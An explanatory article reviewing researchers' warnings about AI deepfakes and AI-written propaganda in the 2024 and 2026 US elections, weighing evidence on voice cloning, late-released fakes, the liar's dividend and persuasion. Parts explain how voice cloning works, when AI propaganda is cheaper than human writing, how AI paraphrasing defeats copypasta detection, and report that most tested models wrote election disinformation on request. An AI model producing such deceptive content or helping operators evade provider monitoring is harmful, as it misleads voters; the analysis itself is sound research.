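# Election researchers' warnings about AI deepfakes and propaganda before the 2024 elections

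## Who gave the warnings and what they claimed

In 2023 and 2024, several American researchers and policy groups warned that artificial intelligence would make deception cheaper and more convincing in the 2024 elections, especially the US presidential election in November. They expected fake recordings of candidates and propaganda mass-produced by AI, and they expected voters to stop trusting genuine evidence.

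Part of the alarm came from timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers in fluent prose, on November 30, 2022, three weeks after the midterm elections. The 2024 presidential campaign would be the first with such a tool in general use, and the first with cheap programs that create a lifelike picture from a typed description or copy a voice from a short recording. Mekela Panditharatne and Noah Giansiracusa made this the starting point of *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*, which the Brennan Center published in 2023. They also warned that AI could mislead voters without anyone intending it. Search engines were adding chatbots, so large numbers of voters would for the first time be reading election information that AI had produced, including its mistakes.

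### The tools and the terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A language model is a generative AI system that produces text, and ChatGPT runs on one. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In Microsoft Research's *AI and democracy with Madeleine Daepp and Robert Osazuwa Ness*, Ness emphasized intent, saying that the maker of a political deepfake wants a "false record of events", whereas generative AI has plenty of harmless uses. A cheap fake is deceptive media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage.

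In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues defined an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. The definition applies regardless of who runs the operation or whether the message is true, so a domestic campaign that spread accurate claims through invented people would count.

Voice cloning was probably the least familiar of the new abilities. In a common design, a developer trains a speech model on many hours of transcribed recordings from many speakers. The model learns how written words correspond to sounds and how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and pace. To clone someone, a user supplies a clip of their voice, which may last only seconds, and one part of the system reduces it to a list of numbers describing that voice. The user then types a script, and the model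 uses those numbers to generate the script's sounds in that voice, often as a chart of how loud each frequency should be at each instant. A final component turns the chart into audio. A short clip is enough because the model has already learned how speech works in general and needs the clip only to identify one speaker's voice. Politicians are easy targets because hours of their speech are public.

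### The people and institutions

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University's law school, produced the longest run of material. After the 2023 essay, it worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, on a series of essays called *AI and Democracy*, which was already under way when they announced it on November 2, 2023. The announcement, Brennan Center's *Technology and Elections Experts on AI's Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023), listed political advertising, fundraising, voter suppression and the running of elections as topics, and included benefits as well as dangers. Six days later Lawrence Norden, who directs the Center's elections programme, presented its case to senators in a written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023). On May 8, 2024, Harris, Norden and colleagues (2024) published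 a practical guide, *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats*.

The Stanford Internet Observatory had studied real propaganda campaigns before it turned to AI propaganda. Stanford University set it up in 2019 to research the abuse of social media, including child exploitation and false information about elections and vaccines. Renée DiResta, its research manager (research director in some accounts), joined in June 2019. According to her own biography, she had already led an investigation for the Senate Intelligence Committee into the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that posed as American activists online around the 2016 election.

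DiResta also wrote the January 2023 report with Goldstein and four others, as a joint project of the Observatory, the Georgetown center and OpenAI. The six disclosed that several of them worked for AI developers. The report grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, so most of the thinking behind it predates ChatGPT. They wrote that, as of 2022, no free online tool could generate text of the best available quality at scale, and they listed the arrival of easy-to-use tools among their open questions. The release of ChatGPT a few weeks before they published largely settled that question.

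Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, specialises in detecting manipulated media. He was chief science officer of GetReal Labs, which sells such detection, and had advised Truepic, whose software records where and when a photograph was taken. Both firms sell products meant to address the problem he warned about. That is a reason to look closely at his forecasts, though some of his expertise also comes from his work with these firms.

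### The forerunner: DiResta in 2020

The argument about volume is older than ChatGPT. In September 2020 DiResta published an essay in *The Atlantic*, *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that few people could then use. Her main example was "Alice Donovan", a freelance writer invented by Russian military intelligence, which spent 18 months pitching articles under that name to CounterPunch, a left-leaning American site, and placed several. It also invented a Syrian news centre and its staff.

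DiResta was interested in how the operation was exposed. Its officers had to fill the pages of a fake outlet, so they plagiarised real publications and each other and used stolen photographs, all of which an editor can find with a search. A later Russian front used AI-generated faces instead of stolen photographs and hired real journalists to write for it, but the journalists then gave interviews. Both operations left evidence when they took shortcuts to avoid writing articles themselves. A language model would write the articles without leaving such evidence, and operators much less skilled than a Russian agency could use one. She asked readers to imagine propaganda whose sources are untraceable and whose supply is "essentially infinite".

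DiResta's essay argues well about the production of propaganda but is less clear about its results. She acknowledged that very few of the fake centre's articles had reached a mass audience, but she counted it as a success for the propagandist if the material merely spread cynicism or confusion. That standard makes it hard to tell when an operation has failed.

### The Observatory's contraction

The Observatory's election work ended before the 2024 election. Alex Stamos, its founding director, left in November 2023. In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* first reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, that others on the eight-person team had, at the university's prompting, been looking for work, and that the lab would do no research on the 2024 election or later ones. Stanford disputed the word "dismantled". Its spokesperson said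 that research on child safety and other online harms, a journal, a conference and a teaching consortium would continue under new leadership, but did not list election research.

This grew out of a political fight over the Election Integrity Partnership, a joint project with the University of Washington that tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and 2022. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, led an investigation into whether government agencies, technology companies and academics had colluded to suppress conservative speech. Conservative groups sued over similar allegations. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) reported that Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" when the news from Stanford came out.

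Stamos and DiResta replied that the attacks had "no merit". DiResta answered more fully in a *New York Times* essay that June, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *I study disinformation. This election will be grim* (2024). Critics had accused the Partnership of getting 22 million tweets censored. She explained that the number was the team's count of viral election rumours, made and published after the 2020 vote. The project's students reported some posts to platforms, and some of the posts they examined had come from state and local officials through a nonprofit clearinghouse. She wrote that the platforms usually did nothing, and when they acted they mainly added a label or a fact check. Both sides therefore agree that researchers, officials and platforms were in contact, but they dispute whether this amounted to government censorship. DiResta told Chopra and Pigman (2024), in *US disinformation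 researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'*, that the committee had found nothing to support the censorship theory.

Accounts of Stanford's motive differ slightly. Platformer inferred that the university had come to see the lab as more trouble than it was worth. DiResta told Chopra and Pigman that Stanford chose to stop rapid-response election research and that many contracts lapsed for lack of funding. The two explanations are compatible, since the lawsuits had cost Stanford millions of dollars and the Observatory was struggling to raise money. The team had tracked election rumours as they spread in 2020 and 2022 but did not do so in 2024, so the record of that year is thinner.

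DiResta moved to Georgetown and was an associate research professor there by the time the Council on Foreign Relations held its post-election meeting, *Understanding the Information Environment of the 2024 Election*. The Brennan Center kept publishing on AI and election disinformation. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Norden about the center's latest brief on the subject in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* in August 2026.

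### Three kinds of claim, and how firmly each was made

The warnings combine claims that need different kinds of evidence. Some are capability claims, about what the tools can do. For example, the Brennan Center essay says deepfake audio "can now clone a person's voice with remarkably little training data", which anyone with the software can check in an afternoon.

A use claim is about whether people will use the tools to deceive. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that the latest models had "a high probability of being adopted" by the people who run influence operations. Investigators have to find cases to test this, and because propagandists hide their work, any count is a minimum.

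Effect claims are about whether AI-generated material will change votes or trust. Farid made the boldest one, writing in August 2024 that AI-generated misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election". Effect claims are also the hardest to find evidence for. Researchers can count clicks and shares, but Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that these are poor measures of influence. It is also difficult to know what the material changed without a comparable group of people who never saw it.

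The Brennan Center essay by Panditharatne and Giansiracusa opens with a fake recording of a Chicago mayoral candidate. Someone probably used an AI tool to make it, but a view count in the thousands doesn't show how anyone voted. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa mostly distinguished between the tools and their effects on elections. They described the tools in the present tense and the harms with "could" and "may", and ended on AI's "potential to dramatically change elections and threaten democracy", though a hurried reader might easily have missed the word "potential".

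Goldstein and colleagues were more cautious still, but not throughout. They wrote that their projections were "not intended as explicit forecasts", but this applied only to the part of the report on how the technology might develop over the following years. They made a "high confidence judgment" that language models would be useful for influence operations, while calling the exact form of that use unclear. They were bolder in the online summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, where they expected language models to "likely transform" such operations.

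Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, gave a milder warning. In *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023), its staff called AI "an amplifier of threats rather than a new root cause" and doubted that it would bring new kinds of danger in 2024. They were less worried about the popular scenario of a single devastating deepfake in the last days of the campaign than about familiar methods, such as voter suppression and the harassment of election officials, being carried out faster and on a larger scale.

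Farid said "definitely" but immediately added that nobody knew how big the effect would be. That claim is almost impossible to refute, since a handful of changed votes would satisfy it. Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank, was his opponent in Farid and McIsaac (2024), *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, but he also accepted that there would be some impact, and the two men disagreed only about its size.

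McIsaac expected AI to do little harm. Sixty per cent of states had finished their primaries without any meaningful disruption from it, officials were rehearsing their responses, and polls showed that most Americans already expected AI deception, which he argued would put them on their guard. Farid had already argued in his opening statement that misinformation would not need to move many people, because a few tens of thousands of votes in the right states had decided the last two presidential elections. In his reply to McIsaac, he said the harm to public trust had come as "a million cuts" rather than one dramatic event. His examples were the belief that Donald Trump had won in 2020, the rumour about microchips in Covid vaccines, and the denial of climate change, all of which he said had happened without the full power of generative AI. They show that many Americans believe false things,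 but not how much AI would add. Farid also saw dangers besides AI, noting that cheap fakes of President Biden, some of them just trimmed video, had flooded social media that summer.

DiResta's position had shifted by 2024. In December 2023, she and the British researcher Carl Miller were guests on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *How Will AI Affect the 2024 Elections?* (2023), which the producers advertised as a report on how AI would increase the risks to elections. Her clearest forecast came in the essay that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted six months later, and AI has a minor part in it. She mentioned fake audio in a European election and the use of OpenAI's tools by Russian and Chinese operators, but she predicted that the greatest impact would once again come from "the domestic rumor mill" rather than from other countries.

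DiResta described how the rumor mill had worked in 2020. Someone posted a photograph, such as one of a suitcase near a polling place, as proof of fraud and tagged influencers with large followings. The influencers shared it with the words "Big if true!", the platforms' algorithms spread it further, and partisan media picked it up. None of these steps requires AI, and the photograph can be real. By 2024, DiResta's concern had shifted from the supply of falsehoods to the network that distributes them.

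Others had also come to expect less impact from AI before the vote. On October 17, 2024, the Atlantic Council (2024), a foreign policy think tank, wrote that few deepfakes had "landed with the impact observers dreaded" and that audiences had treated most of them more like memes than credible evidence.

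## Fake recordings of candidates, and real recordings dismissed as fake

The fear that a deepfake could decide an election rests on four premises:

1. Convincing fakes are cheap to make (a capability claim).
2. Someone will release one so close to the vote that there is little time to correct it (a use claim).
3. Enough voters will believe it and act on it (an effect claim).
4. A small shift in votes can decide a close election.

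Farid relied on all four in his August 2024 exchange with McIsaac. The argument depends on each of them, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### What a fake costs, with and without AI

Cloning a voice cost very little by 2024. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, charged as little as $5 a month, Farid wrote after the election in The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*. A cloned voice can also be used in a fake video. To make a lip-sync deepfake, someone adds a new soundtrack to real footage of a politician talking, and a model redraws only the mouth to match the new words.

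The companies' safeguards have not made such material hard to produce. Norden told Hendrix that when the Brennan Center tested popular AI tools in 2026, every one produced at least some deceptive election images or other media. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that follow-up tests that October still found serious flaws.

It is less clear that AI made deception much cheaper. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took every case from WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and judged whether the maker meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks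 and openly had a clone of his voice read them to voters. The other 39 cases comprised four financial scams that used politicians' likenesses and 35 attempts at political deception.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what it would cost to hire a voice actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert to make something similar without AI. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

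Their estimate covers only money, but AI also saves time and removes the need for accomplices, who could reveal the fake. A few hundred dollars per fake is trivial for one recording but not for ten thousand, so the study is more relevant to a single devastating recording than to bulk propaganda.

People trying to deceive voters also seem to use older methods more often. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, which found cheap fakes, made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content among the false claims it documented about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. Someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, so that she seemed to slur her words. In India someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his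 opponent's victory.

Databases like WIRED's contain only the cases that somebody noticed, so they would miss a fake that circulated in private chat groups or that nobody recognised as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the low total could mean that many cases are missing, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, has only 133. Each case also counts once, however many people saw it. Intent and cost are matters of judgement, and Kapoor and Narayanan had already predicted in print that AI would not bring a flood of misinformation. Even so, deepfakes would have to be undercounted much more than cheap fakes to reverse a ratio of seven to one.

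### Three recordings released just before a vote

The premise about timing has held up well. The Chicago recording that opens the Brennan Center essay appeared just before the first round of the mayoral election in February 2023. In it, a voice that sounded like the candidate Paul Vallas said that "in my day" nobody would have minded if a police officer killed 17 or 18 people. Vallas still finished first in that round, with about a third of the vote, and lost the run-off five weeks later. He might have done better without the recording, but the result shows no obvious damage.

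The Slovak case mattered more to the people giving the warnings. Two days before the election of September 30, 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake. Slovakia restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Farid described a nine-point swing, from a four-point lead for Šimečka to a five-point win for the pro-Moscow candidate Robert Fico. He added that nobody could say how much of the swing the audio had caused. Waldman (2024), the Brennan Center's president, wrote that the election "may have been tipped" by the recording.

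The election was parliamentary, not presidential as both men said. Slovaks voted for party lists. Fico's party, Smer, came first with about 23 per cent to Progressive Slovakia's 18, and he became prime minister after it formed a coalition.

The nine-point swing is doubtful too, because it compares an opinion poll with the vote count. On election night, two exit polls still had Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so a late change of mind can't explain why they were wrong. More probably, pollsters were underestimating Smer's support all along. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik also disputed that the recording had swung the election, pointing to an electorate already receptive to pro-Russian disinformation and to politicians' role in spreading it. The audio may have changed some votes, but there is no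 good evidence that it decided the result.

Much more is known about the origins of the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind it, and Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, received $150 to imitate President Biden's voice using ElevenLabs. Two days before the state's Democratic primary, the fake Biden told voters to save their vote for November, as if voting in the primary would use it up. Lingo Telecom carried the calls. Farid put the number of recipients in the tens of thousands, while the state's attorney general had estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

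Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner. It is unclear whether it kept anyone at home. Campaigns often send recorded messages, and a listener could have taken the call for one of them. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore seem too strict in saying it could work only on someone who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. They are more convincing when they argue that a human impersonator could have made the recording about as easily, since Kramer sent everyone the same one.

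### How many votes a fake would have to move

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested deepfakes on 5,750 Americans in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. Up to half found a fabricated video of a politician credible. But the same false story was about as credible when presented as a written headline or an audio recording, which fits the finding that older methods of deception still work.

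A voter can also believe a fake without changing their vote because of it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people mostly accept falsehoods that suit their existing views. If so, a fake scandal will mainly convince people who already planned to vote against the candidate.

A hypothetical example illustrates Farid's point about narrow margins, where even a small effect could matter. Suppose a fake reaches 1,000,000 voters and 0.5 per cent of them switch from its target to the opponent. Those 5,000 switches change the margin by 10,000 votes, because each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the same 5,000 people stayed at home instead, the margin would change by only 5,000. Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 10,457 votes, so a shift of 10,000 would almost have reversed the result.

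Harris's easiest way to win the 2024 election would have been to carry Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which Donald Trump won by about 230,000 votes in total. Some 115,000 of his voters would have had to switch to her, in the right proportions across the three states. If a fake had persuaded 0.5 per cent of the voters it reached to switch, a hypothetical rate, it would have had to reach 23 million voters, more than the roughly 16 million people who voted in those states. A higher rate would lower that number, and a few hundred votes can decide local contests. The Atlantic Council warned in October 2024 that races with less national coverage might be less resilient.

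### Can anyone test the "million cuts"?

McIsaac thought that competition between companies would keep improving the software that detects fakes. Farid was less hopeful. In his Cairo Review essay, he explained that millions of people may have seen a fake by the time someone has flagged it, analysed it and published a correction. His reply to McIsaac, though, was mostly about the "million cuts" to public trust, not a single decisive fake.

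That claim is very hard to refute because Farid did not say how much of the damage he attributed to AI, or what level of trust would prove him wrong. National trends in trust can't be used to test it either, because, as McIsaac pointed out, trust in American institutions had been falling for decades.

For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain either a well-known fake video of Barack Obama or a version that revealed the trick, then compared their trust in news. The deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. This is decent evidence that a single deepfake can reduce trust. To find out whether the effects add up, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly over months or years and record what they had seen.

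McIsaac called healthy public scepticism a bulwark against deception, but the British result suggests that sceptical voters may also doubt genuine recordings.

### The liar's dividend

Politicians can exploit that doubt. The Brennan Center's example comes from Gabon, whose president went abroad for medical treatment in 2018 and stayed away for months. Conspiracy theories spread, and the government released a video to prove that he was alive. Opponents called it a digital forgery, although it was probably authentic. Very few people could have made a convincing deepfake of a president then, but the accusation was plausible because people had heard that deepfakes were possible.

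In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to create the large crowd in a photograph of one of her rallies, but the photograph was real. Farid saw a possible motive besides vanity. If Trump lost the election, which he went on to win, he could cite the supposedly fake crowds as evidence that Harris's votes were fake too.

These cases show that politicians use the tactic, but not whether it works. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether it does in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. They showed participants reports of real scandals involving politicians, some as text and some as video. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The politician stressed how hard it had become to know what was true in one version,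 and urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents in another. The researchers compared how much each group supported the politician.

Both kinds of false denial raised support when the scandal was reported in text, even among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. They were largely ineffective against video. They did not lower general trust in the media, which is some evidence against the idea that every such lie adds to a wider collapse of trust.

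The finding on video is the most reassuring, but it may not last. The researchers ran their experiments before convincing AI video was cheap to make, and voters who have since seen a lot of it may be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real video fake. Kapoor and Narayanan reject most of the deepfake argument, but they count this problem, the liar's dividend, among the real dangers of AI-generated content.

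### The 2026 midterms

PolitiFact's review of the 2024 campaign, *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), concluded that AI had not defined it. Two years later political deepfakes were common, at least in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed 164 ads that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May. By October the project had found 220, at a cost of $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). The total for the 2024 cycle was about $50,000. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the vote, put the final total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

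These counts include ads that use AI without faking anyone's words or actions. They are also too low, because the Wesleyan Media Project finds ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own staff's viewing, and so tends to catch obvious cases and miss subtle ones. In September, 69 per cent of the ads on its list carried no AI disclaimer.

Republican candidates and groups that supported them accounted for 80 per cent of the ads on the September list and 83 per cent of the spending. Pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11 per cent of the ads and 14 per cent of the spending. The list would exaggerate the gap if Democrats used AI in less visible ways, but the parties did seem to differ in strategy. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, found Republicans going "all in" while Democrats avoided AI ads and attacked their opponents for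 using them. PolitiFact reported that both parties had used AI in the Texas primaries.

Some of the ads were both lifelike and crude. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) described one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Fishback, who was running in the Republican primary for governor of Florida, hosting a party for Iranian leaders. In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity released six ads within days that used AI to mock James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In one, a realistic fake of Talarico called Jesus "a radical feminist".

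Most warnings before 2024 focused on anonymous or foreign deceivers and on fakes that appeared too late to correct. Much of what appeared in 2026 was ordinary attack advertising that domestic campaigns and political groups ran for months. The Brennan Center essay had noted an early example, a video the Republican National Committee made with AI in April 2023 to imagine the crises of a second Biden term.

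Talarico won, and Republicans did badly across the country. NPR's post-election report (Javaid, 2026) was headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Election results can't establish that the ads didn't sway voters, because Talarico might have won by more without them. The ads may even have helped him, since he ran ads attacking them and ended another ad with the line "Made by humans, not AI". A proper measurement would compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads, and no such result had appeared by the end of November. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their advertising and had plenty left to try.

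## Propaganda and false voting information produced at scale

Faking public opinion takes thousands of posts, comments or articles, so the cost of each one matters more than it does for a single fake recording. In a January 2023 report, Goldstein and colleagues made the fullest case that AI would lower that cost. They covered only text, partly because researchers had paid it less attention than fake images and video and partly because readers struggle to tell when AI wrote something.

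### What the 2023 report predicted

Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, of more kinds. Firms that sell propaganda for hire would gain an advantage by automating their writing, and AI companies would struggle to keep them out because marketing firms have many legitimate uses for language models. Campaigns would also grow, as operators could test more messages on one platform before spreading the best ones to others, write a different article for each type of reader, or use chatbots to argue with people one at a time. Foreign propagandists would make fewer of the mistakes in slang and local knowledge that had exposed them before.

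Election researchers had some early evidence that one person could use AI to produce propaganda at scale. A researcher had trained a freely available model on messages from 4chan, an anonymous forum, and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. A Harvard medical student had submitted AI-written comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

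Researchers also predicted that propaganda would become harder to find. In the mid-2010s, operators often had hundreds of automated accounts post the same sentence, a practice known as copypasta. Software can easily find identical text and link every account that posted it. A language model can word the same opinion in hundreds of ways, so a search for identical text finds nothing. Software can compare the meaning of posts instead, but it would also flag many of a candidate's real supporters, who say similar things. Investigators then have to rely on other evidence, such as when the accounts post and which links they share.

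Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, used ChatGPT to paraphrase copied posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that Democrats stole the 2020 election and the other promoting a Covid conspiracy theory. The paraphrases' vocabulary was 44 per cent more varied, and they kept most of the original meaning. The best available detectors did not recognise them as AI-written.

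Propagandists also no longer seem to need much local knowledge. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 2,200 requests for British election disinformation, including false voting dates for particular areas and invented scandals about members of Parliament. Most of the models complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, and the few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections. For most models released since 2022, the 2,340 people who took part in experiments failed to recognise the text as AI-written more than half the time.

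### When AI is cheaper than a human writer

Goldstein and colleagues worked out when a propagandist would save money by using AI. Suppose the propagandist needs *n* posts and pays *w* dollars an hour. If one person writes *L_h* posts an hour, the work takes *n/L_h* hours, so:

human cost = *n* × *w* / *L_h*

With AI, a person reads the model's posts and throws out the bad ones. If a share *p* of them is usable, the model must generate *n/p* posts to yield *n* good ones. The reviewer reads *L_r* posts an hour, and each post costs *c* to generate, so:

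AI cost = (*n/p*) × (*w/L_r* + *c*)

Generating a short post costs almost nothing, so *c* can be dropped. AI is then cheaper when *nw/(pL_r)* is less than *nw/L_h*. Cancelling *n* and *w* and rearranging gives:

*L_r/L_h* > 1/*p*

The left side is how many times faster a person reviews posts than writes them, and the right side is how many posts that person must review, on average, to find a usable one.

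Take a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 posts with a wage of $15 an hour, where a person can write 10 posts an hour or review 60:

| Method | Posts written or reviewed | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human writing | 1,000 | 100 | $1,500 |
| AI, 25 per cent usable | 4,000 | about 67 | $1,000 |
| AI, 10 per cent usable | 10,000 | about 167 | $2,500 |

Reviewing is six times faster than writing here, so AI saves money if more than one post in six is usable.

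*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), by one of the report's authors, used more realistic numbers. It relied on press reports about Russian propaganda workers, who earned roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. Those ranges imply an average cost of 44 cents a post. Across 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain figures, AI began to save money, on average, when about 25 per cent of its output was usable. If 75 per cent was usable, a propagandist could save more than $3 million on ten million posts, or over two-thirds of the cost of having people write them.

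That saving is a large percentage but not much money for a government. Ten million posts is about twice what Twitter attributed to Russia in the data it released for late 2018 to 2021, and human writers could produce them for around $4.4 million. The saving may matter more to a small group, which could cut the cost of 100,000 posts from $44,000 to under $15,000. This supports the prediction that more people would take up propaganda. But Musser counted only the cost of writing, and noted that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

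AI companies can raise propagandists' costs by catching them and closing their accounts. Musser calculated that if a company detected 10 per cent of a propagandist's outputs, its model would not be worth using. But a banned propagandist can switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. If that model were 90 per cent as reliable as the company's, and both produced usable text more than half the time, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

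### A survey experiment and a real Russian-linked site

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested whether propaganda written by GPT-3 could persuade people, using 8,221 American participants in December 2021. They began with six short articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, and asked it to write three new versions. Participants rated the main claims of four articles without reading them, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

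Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim. Agreement rose to 47.4 per cent among those who read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who read GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point. Excluding them raised GPT-3's figure to 45.6 per cent, and the gap with the real propaganda was no longer statistically significant. With better prompts and only the most persuasive article on each topic, GPT-3 reached 52.7 per cent, higher than the real propaganda's figure. That last result overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness because the researchers used the survey results to pick its best articles.

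The experiment is good evidence that an early language model could write propaganda nearly as well as these professionals, but weaker evidence of how people would respond to it outside a survey. Participants were asked to read the articles, answered questions immediately afterwards, and probably knew little about most of the topics.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied an operation that adopted AI partway through. DC Weekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. At first it mostly copied stories from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Around September 20, 2023, its operators began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles appeared with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favoured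 Republicans and Trump.

The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before. The researchers also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. The newer articles were not significantly less persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible.

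Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed at DC Weekly at the same time. Cheaper writing is unlikely to explain the higher output, because the site had been copying its articles, which costs almost nothing. AI did let the operators give mainstream stories a pro-Russian or pro-Republican slant and avoid detection by a text search. The researchers could still trace many stories to their sources, because the rewritten versions appeared on the same day with the same pictures and quotations.

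### Whether more propaganda reaches more people

DC Weekly's best-known story falsely claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and it did damage because people with their own audiences, including members of Congress, passed it on. The operators had crafted that story carefully, while most of the AI-written articles probably served to make the site look like a real news outlet.

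The main objection to the warnings about volume is that a propagandist who doubles the supply of false material gains few extra readers. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, made this objection in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), and Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar view from their study of 78 election deepfakes. The internet already held more false material than anyone could read. Most people give politics little attention and get their news from a few familiar sources, and the minority who seek out false stories already had no trouble finding them.

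The evidence from real operations in 2024 mostly fits this. In *Disrupting Deceptive Uses of AI by Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI described five campaigns that had used its models and found that using them had not meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and it could not have found operations that ran models on their own computers.

Volume might still matter by making an opinion seem popular. Goldstein, DiResta and their colleagues warned that AI could help small groups "make themselves look much larger online than they are". A voter who sees hundreds of accounts express the same opinion may take it for the majority view, and then adopt it or keep quiet about disagreeing, even if no single post is persuasive.

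Dash and colleagues found limited support for this idea. They showed 1,200 people posts from the two conspiracy campaigns, either copied word for word or paraphrased by AI, and compared them with a control group. Compared with the control group, people who saw the paraphrased posts thought the campaigns' broad claims had more public support. The increase was smaller for copied posts and not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of post was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that paraphrasing works better. Neither version clearly made participants as a whole more likely to believe the claims, although in an unplanned analysis the paraphrased posts affected Republicans' beliefs more than Democrats'.

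Conversations with chatbots have had clearer effects on people's opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions more than a short written message did. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

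Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for Harris and Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of support, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

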